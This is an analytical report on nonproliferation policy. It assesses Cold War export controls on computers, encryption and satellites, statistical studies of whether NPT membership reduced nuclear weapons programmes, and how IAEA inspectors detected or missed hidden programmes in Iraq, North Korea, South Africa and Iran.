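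The Soviets' use of the technology they acquired is more encouraging for defenders of export controls. They modelled a family of mainframes on the IBM 370 and closely copied an Intel microprocessor, keeping most of its part number. The panel thought such copying might even have widened the gap with the West, because it tied Soviet industry to ageing designs. On this view, a few stolen chips did little harm. The panel worried more about "keystone" equipment, machines that let a factory produce other goods in quantity. Its example was precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviets had bought legally. The propeller-milling machines that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sold them in the 1980s were also keystone equipment.

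### What the delay cost

The only serious attempt to put a money value on the benefits was a 1985 Pentagon study. Its experts picked 79 important cases from some 2,000 applications to export to the Soviet bloc, most of them refused. They estimated that approval would have saved the Soviets $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year for 13 years and cost NATO about as much in countermeasures. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* quotes a much larger Pentagon figure, $20 billion to $50 billion a year, and argues that the West pays twice for leaked technology, once to develop it and once to defend against it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* reports that its panel found no support for the larger figure in the text of the Pentagon's report, and that the panel asked for the underlying data but did not get them. The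 panel also objected that the Pentagon had not checked whether the Soviets could obtain the goods elsewhere, which amounts to assuming that they could not.

The panel's consultant, William Finan, estimated in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* that the controls directly cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Lost sales to the Soviet bloc and China made up only $1.4 billion of this. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion, because American rules also covered foreign products that contained American parts. A European computer maker that used an American chip might need Washington's permission to resell the finished machine, and could avoid the paperwork by buying a Japanese chip. The panel heard repeatedly in Europe that companies were doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs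 Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Of CoCom's 17 members, only the United States imposed such re-export controls, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

Finan thought his figure conservative because it left out long-term damage to customer relations. But it consists mostly of lost sales, which are not the same as a loss to the economy, because the workers and capital can make something else. The Congressional Research Service (2000) explained that the true cost is the lost gain from trade, usually a fraction of the lost sales, and reported estimates from $500 million to $14 billion a year. Finan also added lost profits to lost export sales, which seems to count some money twice. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon's official for trade security, dismissed the panel's advice, saying it "would unwind what is a very effective program" (Los Angeles Times, *High-Tech Curbs Backed*,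 1987).

Finan's $9.3 billion can't fairly be compared with the Pentagon's $1 billion, because he covered the whole system and the Pentagon only 79 cases. His breakdown is more useful than his total. By value, about 94 per cent of licensed trade fell below the top level of military importance. Controls on these ordinary goods cost the most, since foreign competitors were strongest there, and gained the least. An American customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs." The panel therefore wanted a shorter list, though it still judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" in the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. One obstacle to shortening the list was the unanimity rule, which let a single member keep an obsolete item on it.

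### Computers and the moving threshold

Obsolete lists were an especially serious problem for computers. American officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence above a threshold. The threshold had to be high enough to exempt office equipment but low enough to catch machines for designing weapons, and the right level kept changing as computers got faster. If officials set a threshold at ten times the speed of an ordinary computer, and ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, an ordinary computer will reach the threshold in five years.

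In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for controlling computer exports. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The performance threshold above which a computer needed an export license was lower for military buyers in that tier than for civilian ones until August 2000, when a single threshold replaced both.

| Announced | Licence threshold for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
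|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

This is a 27-fold rise in a little over six years, or a doubling about every 16 months. After it emerged in 1997 that American companies had sold fast computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences, Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and required officials to check on the machine afterwards. The president could raise this threshold, but at first any change took 180 days to take effect. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

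Buyers could also link ordinary machines into a cluster. In 1994, the National Academies' *High-Performance Computing* reported that manufacturers were selling about 500,000 workstations a year worldwide, far too many to track. A cluster does poorly at problems that require processors to constantly exchange results, but it is good enough for many others.

Officials could have raised the threshold to free the mass market and still protected a lead of a few years, if they had kept it just below the fastest machines. Members of Congress made the narrower complaint that the administration kept raising the threshold without explaining how this affected security. The effect depended on the buyer. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and that simulating a modern warhead takes secret data from real tests as well as a fast computer. Denying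 fast machines therefore mattered most for states that had already tested nuclear weapons, above all Russia and China. The United States has nonetheless returned to performance thresholds in its rules on AI chips since 2022.

### Encryption

Until the end of 1996, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition to protect its ability to read foreign messages. Companies could export mass-market software if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A computer trying a million keys a second can test them all in 13 days, but would need almost 2,300 years to test every 56-bit key.

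The limit on key length weakened because faster computers made short keys useless and strong encryption was already available abroad. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle machines at research institutes to break a message encrypted with the export version of the Netscape browser. It took eight days. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had spread around the world after its release in 1991. When the law still barred exporting its code as software, volunteers printed the code in books, shipped them legally to Europe and scanned the pages. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

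President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list at the end of 1996. For two years companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. Few customers wanted encryption whose keys the US government could recover. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. From January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

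Defenders of the rules can fairly say that they kept encryption weak in everyday products for most of a decade, and that American eavesdroppers must have gained, though how much is secret. But the harm continued after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, so an attacker could trick a modern browser into using one.

### Satellites

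In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed seconds after lift-off. Engineers from Loral, the satellite's manufacturer, helped review the failure and passed findings to the Chinese without a licence. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that help of this kind had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could also benefit missiles. Congress had by then ordered the government to treat commercial satellites and their parts as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) from March 1999.

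Unlike the ordinary re-export rules, ITAR applies however small the share of listed American parts in a foreign product. One listed component could put a whole European satellite under American jurisdiction, and the US government would not let it launch on a Chinese rocket. Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing an "ITAR-free" satellite without listed American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several. But the label proved unreliable, and Thales gave up the line around 2013 after an American supplier admitted misclassifying some of its components.

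How much American industry lost is disputed. One widely repeated figure is that the American share of the market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. Another is that it fell from 83 per cent in 1999 to 50 per cent in 2008. The two figures cannot describe the same market, and the first starts four years before the rule changed. The telecoms crash after 2000 and stronger European manufacturers also played a part. The market is also small. In a year with 20 orders for large communications satellites, one order moves the share by five points. It is safer to conclude that the rule gave foreign manufacturers a reason to design satellites without American parts than to blame it for the whole decline.

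In January 2013 Congress restored the president's power to return satellites to ordinary export controls, and from 2014 the government did so for most of them. The ban on sending satellites to China remained, so the reform mainly removed the burden of dealing with friendly buyers.

### After CoCom

When CoCom closed in 1994, its members could not agree on an equally strict successor. With the Soviet Union gone, most would no longer let Washington veto their sales. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, has no declared target countries and admitted Russia from the start. If one member refuses a licence for certain sensitive goods, another may still approve the same sale but must tell the others within 60 days.

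Members can therefore undercut one another without breaking the rules. Changes to the lists also require consensus, so one member can block them, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has done so. For a fast-moving technology, this can be worse than having no common list, because the agreed thresholds stay the same while the goods improve.

Governments that want new controls have increasingly acted outside it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than 30 of them adopted similar restrictions on exports to Russia. In 2024 Britain, France, Canada and several others added quantum computers to their national control lists, with almost identical technical descriptions. The United States did the same that September, and waived many of its licence requirements for countries with equivalent rules. The 1987 panel had recommended much the same design, with strict common controls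 on exports to outsiders and freer trade among members. But a small coalition only works if it includes the main suppliers, and each government has to defend its rules at home without being able to cite a wider agreement.

### What separates the cases

The case for controls is strongest for equipment that few countries make and that a buyer cannot easily copy from a sample. A precision grinder needs spare parts, operators and a factory that can meet its tolerances. Encryption software needs none of these and is free to copy, so one leak can supply everyone. Desktop computers fall in between, because they are physical goods but there were soon too many to track.

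Agreement among suppliers matters as much as their number. When President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass in 1978, the contract eventually went to a French firm, even though France belonged to CoCom. American firms lost satellite sales in the same way, on a larger scale, because Europe could build satellites and had not adopted the American rule. Controls imposed by one country can still make sense where that country has a real monopoly, but they also give everyone else a reason to end the monopoly.

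The CoCom record may also make export controls look more effective than they would be against other targets. CoCom's main target was a closed economy that was poor at turning imported samples into production. The same controls may cause less delay and help create a competitor when the target can absorb the technology it gets and build the rest itself, as India and China later did in several fields.

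## Whether joining the nuclear treaty changed what states did

NPT members have sought nuclear weapons far less often than states outside the treaty. The treaty may have restrained them, but the gap would appear even if it did nothing, because governments that didn't want a bomb had the least reason not to sign. Researchers call this the selection problem, and it prevents any simple test of whether treaties or power kept the number of nuclear states low.

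An invented example shows how misleading it can be to compare treaty members with non-members. Suppose 100 states have little wish for a bomb and 40 have a strong one. Five per cent of the uninterested states start a weapons programme, and 40 per cent of the eager ones do. Joining the treaty changes neither rate. Most uninterested states join, and most eager ones stay out.

| | Members | Members that start a programme | Outsiders | Outsiders that start a programme |
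|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little wish for a bomb | 80 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Strong wish for a bomb | 10 | 4 | 30 | 12 |
| All states | 90 | 8 (9 per cent) | 50 | 13 (26 per cent) |

In this example, members start programmes about a third as often as outsiders, even though joining changed no government's behaviour. Within each row, members and outsiders start programmes at the same rate, which is 40 per cent for eager governments. In real data, nobody can see which row a government belongs in, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that.

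Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* provides some direct evidence that states sort themselves in this way. Among the 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, those that were involved in military conflicts or had nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. The same problem complicates research on sanctions, because leaders deterred by the threat of sanctions never start a programme, as reviewers of Nicholas Miller's book on the subject noted for the scholarly forum ISSF.

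Some members did want a bomb, however. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes governments that planned to build one but joined under pressure from allies, and then faced inspections and the threat of sanctions. Others inherited the treaty from an earlier government and could not leave without revealing their plans. The treaty constrains such governments, but in the data they look the same as members that never wanted a bomb.

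Even a treaty that only sorted states by their existing intentions could have some effect. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow (2015) argued that other governments can learn something about a state's intentions from its membership in several nonproliferation agreements, taken together. If so, membership lowers a rival's estimate of the chance that the state is building a bomb.

### What pushes states towards a bomb

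The statistical work rests largely on two data sets. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, classified states by whether they were exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state takes a step in a given year if it has not already done so. Economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great-power security guarantee and weak ties to the world economy were all strongly associated with proliferation. The finding on guarantees and threats fits the explanation based on interest and power.

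Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke built the other data set, which separated deciding to start a programme from possessing weapons. In their 2007 study, they found that NPT members were less likely to start programmes, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation worldwide. The selection problem could explain the first result. The second is hard to interpret because the treaty came into force only once, while nuclear technology was spreading and the Cold War was changing.

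Later work did not settle the matter. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 quantitative studies. According to CSIS, six found less proliferation among treaty members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The 13 studies were not independent tests. In their introduction to a 2014 collection of such research, Gartzke and Kroenig noted that most contributors used or adapted the measures from the same two data sets.

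### The best estimate of the treaty's effect

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT in each year, given its other characteristics. They then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. In the invented table, this is like trying to identify each state's row and comparing states only within the same row.

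A study that matched treaty members with similar non-members estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14 per cent chance for a member. It also found that members were less likely to acquire the weapons. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that researchers can match states only on characteristics they can measure. If governments hid their wish for a bomb, some of the matched pairs were not really alike.

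Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggested that only quite large hidden differences would reverse the result. As a rough illustration, suppose that the treaty has no effect, and that governments that secretly want nuclear weapons pursue them in 20 per cent of years, while all others do so in 1 per cent. To produce the two estimates, governments that secretly want the weapons would have to account for about 30 per cent of non-members' years and less than 1 per cent of members' years, even after matching.

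The sixfold difference is large but not absurd. The states that stayed out for decades included India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, all of which sought or explored a bomb. As membership became nearly universal, fewer ordinary states remained outside to compare with members. Selection therefore probably explains some of the difference, though it would have to be strong to explain all of it.

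Comparing members with outsiders could also understate the treaty's effect, because the comparison can't measure a benefit that both share. If a state joins and its rival outside the treaty feels safer and drops its own programme, that counts as restraint by an outsider and narrows the gap between the two groups. The treaty's export rules also make it harder for outsiders to get supplies.

Comparing members with one another over time avoids part of this difficulty. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022), used data on weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when others had recently committed more violations. This is what we would expect if governments keep their promise partly because they think others are keeping theirs. His book *Signing Away the Bomb* uses archival evidence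 from Australia and Switzerland to argue that governments were also reluctant to join the treaty and give up the nuclear option until they had some assurance that others would comply.

Violations may also have come close together because several states had the same supplier. Between 1987 and 2002 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan helped supply nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all of which belonged to the treaty. A single supplier can enable several violations within a few years even if the buyers pay no attention to one another.

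### Few cases and disputed dates

Only four states have built a first nuclear device since the treaty opened for signature in 1968: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Only North Korea had joined the treaty before building its device. Researchers get larger samples by studying attempts as well as successes, and by counting each state once for every year. But counting by year adds no new cases of states building a device, and 30 years of observations on Switzerland are not 30 separate tests of the treaty.

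Attempts are also harder to date than tests. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) complained that researchers seldom checked whether their findings held when they used other plausible start and end dates for programmes. They also thought the studies overlooked motives that are hard to quantify, such as prestige and the power of bureaucracies.

Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, record Australia and Egypt as having had no weapons programme, although both appear on many lists of states that sought or explored a bomb. This is defensible if a programme means serious work on producing weapons, but it leaves out two governments that changed course. Small errors in timing also matter. A state that stopped work the year before it ratified the treaty appears to have already decided against the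 bomb, but if the stop date is recorded two years too late, the same state appears to have cheated as a member and then stopped.

Such choices can carry over into later projects. PNNL, an American national laboratory, checked its model for forecasting proliferation against Singh and Way's categories, which its researchers treated as the "truth" about each country. A model can score well on such a test by reproducing mistakes in the data.

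Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, retested 31 variables from this literature by rerunning the analyses with many combinations of other variables and checking whether a model built on one part of the data could predict the rest. Most of the variables did not explain past proliferation well, and even more failed to improve predictions. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, a published reply, agreed about the weaknesses but said most experts already understood them. Bell's results do not prove that the variables have no effect. A real cause can be hard to detect with so few cases, especially if its importance changes over time, as Kaplow concluded in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) after testing models from one period on data from others.

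### Did foreign help produce bombs?

Some researchers think the supply of technology matters more than what governments want. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied "sensitive assistance", which he defined as help with designing or building a weapon, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that could produce it. He left out ordinary reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges. Twelve states received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, were among the nine that acquired nuclear weapons in that period.

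Using data on 156 countries, Kroenig estimated that sensitive assistance raised the yearly risk of acquiring nuclear weapons about eightfold (a 711 per cent increase). Reaching a certain level of industrial capacity raised it about thirtyfold. He found no clear relationship with openness to trade, although Singh and Way, whose data he used for that measure, had linked proliferation to weak economic integration.

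One objection is that governments already trying to build a bomb are the most likely to ask for a reprocessing plant. Kroenig partly addressed this by looking only at the 18 countries with weapons programmes, where the estimated increase fell to 338 per cent. His standard error implies a 95 per cent range of 13 to about 1,600 per cent. He also matched recipients with similar states that had received no help, and the estimate rose to more than 1,200 per cent. But he matched on traits such as wealth, rivalry and alliances, and had no direct measure of how much a government wanted a bomb.

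Kroenig's yes-or-no measure of nuclear help also treats very different kinds of help alike. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israelis observe French tests. Kroenig also counts Egypt as a recipient because France helped it with reprocessing in 1980, but elsewhere he says Egypt failed to acquire nuclear weapons partly because it could not get substantial help. Libya received enrichment technology and a weapon design but never built a bomb, which fits Alexander Montgomery's objection that equipment is of little use without the practical experience to run it. Kroenig's results did hold up with other acquisition dates and when China, Israel and Pakistan were removed one at a time. His cases are strong evidence that extensive help can speed up a capable and determined state, but the average effect of help is much less certain.

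### The promise of civilian help

The NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology could have made bombs easier to build. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. He argued that even training scientists or supplying research reactors could add to the risk, because it gives a government skills it may later be tempted to use for weapons.

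But his earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, showed that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology, so the link between help and weapons programmes runs at least partly the other way. Suppliers often signed these agreements to strengthen allies or states that shared an enemy with them, and these states may have had their own reasons to want a bomb.

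In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller disputes the wider claim. He found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme brings technical skills, but it also makes secret work easier to notice and gives a government more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors may depend on foreign fuel and parts. Miller and Fuhrmann measured different things, so both could be right. A cooperation agreement may help a government develop weapons if it has no power reactors and little to lose, while a large power industry may discourage a government from trying.

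The closest test of the treaty's own promise is a study of the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps member states use nuclear technology peacefully. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Kaplow and Robert Brown examined the programme's projects since 1972. They found that states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to seek weapons. This finding does not extend to projects on subjects such as crop breeding or cancer treatment. Here too, a government with a secret weapons programme has more reason to ask for fuel-cycle help, so the result does not show that the projects caused the weapons programmes.

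The treaty's promise of civilian technology may have helped some weapons programmes, but the clearest cases of foreign help leading to a bomb took place outside the treaty. The Soviet Union helped China, and France helped Israel, before the treaty existed. Pakistan never joined, and its two main suppliers, France and China, did not join until 1992. Fuhrmann's dissertation also found that states which had legally renounced nuclear weapons were less likely to receive civilian technology, even though they had been promised it in return.

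### Why chemical and biological weapons are harder to test

The chemical and biological conventions have no equivalent of Fuhrmann and Lupu's study. Only four states remain outside the chemical convention, too few for a useful comparison. Researchers could instead compare members before and after they joined, but they would need to know when each weapons programme began and ended. Those dates are hard to establish because a state can hide a small chemical or biological programme in ordinary laboratories, without a nuclear test or a large enrichment plant that outsiders might notice.

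The problem is worse for the biological convention, which has no inspectors. A data set would count a state with a secret programme, such as the Soviet Union, as compliant until somebody exposed the programme. *Our WMD treaties are working*, a review of the main agreements, judges that the chemical and biological conventions have helped curb the spread and use of these weapons, but it relies on historical cases.

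### What would change the verdict

The numbers support the view that joining the nuclear treaty made at least some governments less likely to pursue a bomb. They do not show how many, and the sixfold difference is better read as a high estimate than as a measured effect. They also do not rule out interest and power as explanations. Threats and security guarantees appear in the same studies as likely influences, and pressure from an ally may lead a government both to sign the treaty and to give up its programme.

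Better evidence would come from cases where something unrelated to nuclear weapons decided when a state joined. If an election or a parliamentary crisis delayed ratification in some countries and not in others, researchers could compare their nuclear programmes during the delay. Cabinet papers could also strengthen the case that joining changed what states did, if they showed that a government still planned to build a bomb when it signed and stopped because it feared inspectors would find the work. Evidence that most governments had dropped the idea years earlier would weaken that case.

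Withdrawals from the treaty would also be informative. If several members left for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons and none started a weapons programme, the treaty would look less important than Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate implies. If the departing states' neighbours began weapons work soon afterwards, Kaplow's finding about the effect of other states' violations would deserve more weight.

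## How nuclear inspectors found or missed hidden programmes

Any verdict on the nuclear treaty also depends on how well inspectors find secret weapons programmes. Since 1991 they have been fairly good at showing that a government misreported its declared material, but they have seldom been the first to find an undeclared plant.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. By 1990 its main declared site was Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, where it kept highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied as reactor fuel. Inspectors counted the fuel about twice a year, and none was missing on their last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990.

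Since the early 1980s, however, Iraq had been working on enrichment plants that used none of this fuel. Its engineers relied mainly on calutrons, which use large magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms so that the two isotopes land in different places. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient, so foreign analysts weren't looking for them. Some of the research took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq was also building two large calutron plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, and had a centrifuge project and a site for weapons work.

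The IAEA could have demanded a "special inspection" of a suspicious site, because Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material. But the agency had never used this power at an undeclared site, and it had little information about where to look. Foreign intelligence agencies did not know much more. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than 20.

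The programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector described the calutrons, and analysts found telltale uranium particles on the clothes of foreign hostages Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. In late June inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site near Falluja, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July, about nine years after it began. More came out in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

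Iraq then disclosed that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had prepared to extract the uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a single bomb within months. Allied bombing ended the project. Under the older kind of safeguards, inspectors visited about every six months, so the work could have been far advanced before they counted the fuel again.

### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The following month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, about 1 per cent of a significant quantity, in a single operation in 1990.

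Inspectors sampled North Korea's declared plutonium and reprocessing waste, and wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. They could estimate when the plutonium had been separated because it contained plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. After one year about 4.7 per cent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium, and after three years about 13.5 per cent. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste did not match those in the declared plutonium, which meant that North Korea had separated other plutonium too.

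This showed that the declaration was false, but the agency said the missing amount could be grams or kilograms. To narrow the range, inspectors wanted to sample two places near the plant that appeared to hold reprocessing waste. American satellite photographs showed that North Korea had tried to disguise them. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, requested a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the treaty.

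Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months of starting work, about three years after the country first secretly separated plutonium. But they never established how much plutonium was missing. They lost another chance to do so in 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor and mixed them up, so inspectors could not use them to work out how long the reactor had run.

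Uranium enrichment was harder to detect than plutonium production. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of working on enrichment, but outsiders learned little about its plants until November 2010, when North Korean officials showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that the officials said held 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea had expelled the last inspectors in 2009.

### South Africa after 1991

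South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after secretly dismantling its six bombs. It didn't mention them when it declared its nuclear material that October, and the treaty didn't require it to describe weapons it no longer had. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a programme since 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, but inspectors had no right to examine the plant that made the bomb uranium before South Africa joined the treaty.

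They now had to establish whether South Africa had kept any of that uranium back. They worked through years of the enrichment plant's operating records and drew up a balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

The waste was the difficult part because there was so much of it. If a hypothetical plant had produced 250 tonnes of waste and its operators had mismeasured the share of uranium-235 in it by 0.01 percentage points, the balance would be out by 25 kg, a full significant quantity, even if nobody had stolen anything. South Africa's balance did show apparent discrepancies, so inspectors measured waste again and checked the figures against the plant's history.

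After de Klerk's speech, inspectors also interviewed staff, compared the weapons programme's material records with the declared stock, and watched workers make the Kalahari test shafts unusable. The agency reported in 1993 that it had found no reason to think the declaration incomplete. It took until 2010 to formally conclude that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use, even though the government had opened its sites and wanted inspectors to succeed.

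### From checking books to looking for gaps

In response to the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA started a project in 1993 called "93+2", after the year and the two years its staff expected it to take. The project produced two sets of measures. The agency could adopt the first set, which included routine environmental sampling at declared plants, under existing agreements. The second set needed new legal authority and became the Additional Protocol.

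Several of the protocol's provisions address methods Iraq had used to hide its programme. A state must describe every building on a nuclear site, even those that hold no nuclear material, and report factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit such places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also take samples elsewhere to resolve questions about a declaration.

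The extra information lets analysts compare the parts of a nuclear programme with one another. If a country's mines produce 100 tonnes of uranium a year and its known plants and exports account for 60, analysts can ask about the other 40. They can also check whether scientists have published research on a process that their government says it doesn't use, or whether a company has bought parts that fit no declared plant. Such discrepancies give inspectors reasons to visit particular places, which they lacked in Iraq, but don't prove that a hidden plant exists.

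Inspectors can test such a suspicion with swipe samples. They wipe a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for uranium or plutonium dust. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough for an instrument to measure the mix of isotopes. Dust also settles in cracks and ducts, where it can survive cleaning and repainting. But a particle is little help in estimating the quantity of material, and it may have arrived on equipment from another country.

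Commercial satellite images became useful to inspectors at about the same time. Analysts can spot new buildings, buried pipes or a suddenly bulldozed site, but they can't see inside a tunnel and may overlook an ordinary-looking workshop.

The agency has often used other governments' intelligence to decide where to look, as in North Korea. That intelligence can be wrong, or come from a government with an interest in what inspectors conclude. When inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, the United States claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The inspectors found no evidence that it had, and in March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded that month, and its own search teams later found no revived programme. The case is good evidence that inspectors with wide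 access can correct false accusations as well as uncover cheating.

The agency still has limited staff to follow up leads. Rafael Grossi, its current director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year, at over 1,400 facilities (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). That averages about ten days per facility.

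### Iran from 2002

Iran had been under safeguards since 1974, and the agency knew about its research reactors and laboratories. Wasil and colleagues recount that in 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly exposed the country's secret nuclear work. The group named sites at Arak and at Natanz, where Iran was building a large enrichment plant. In the inspections that followed, Iran acknowledged that its centrifuge programme had begun in 1985, 17 years before the exposure.

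Building the plant at Natanz did not clearly violate Iran's safeguards agreement, because Iran was still under an old rule that required it to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran had broken the agreement by failing to report imported uranium and by testing centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran. It altered the workshop before allowing inspectors to take samples in 2003, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. Some particles at Natanz were highly enriched, which Iran blamed on second-hand parts from abroad. The agency later compared the particles with samples from Pakistan, where the parts came from, and found that most of the evidence supported Iran's explanation.

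Foreign intelligence also exposed the next large plant, an enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow. The United States, Britain and France announced its existence in September 2009. Iran had written to the agency about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it knew that others had found it. Iran argued that the 180-day rule still applied, although it had accepted the stricter rule in 2003.

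The longest dispute concerns older work. In 2018 Israeli agents removed an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel publicly identified a site at Turquzabad. The IAEA (2025) reports that inspectors visited Turquzabad and two other sites, Varamin and Marivan, in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all three. They took no comparable samples at a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had cleared it so thoroughly. The visits to the first three sites relied on the Additional Protocol, which Iran never ratified but applied from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021.

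In May 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had run an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the agency now linked the four sites to uranium missing from Iran's accounts. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iran stored material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018, and that nobody outside Iran knows where it went next. The agency took more than 20 years to reach its conclusions, which were still incomplete.

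In a reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran claimed to have clues that sabotage had contaminated the sites. A particle alone can't rule that out, but sabotage would not explain why Iran cleared Lavisan-Shian. In a June 2025 resolution, the IAEA's board accused Iran of "extensive sanitization and the provision of inaccurate explanations" (IAEA, 2025). The board's case rests on the samples, documents and Iran's conduct taken together.

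### What inspectors lost after June 2025

Inspectors had much better information at Iran's declared enrichment plants. Before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, they visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They watched Iran build up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced. Iran answered, correctly, that the treaty sets no limit on enrichment and that the stock was under full monitoring, but monitoring did not reduce the stock.

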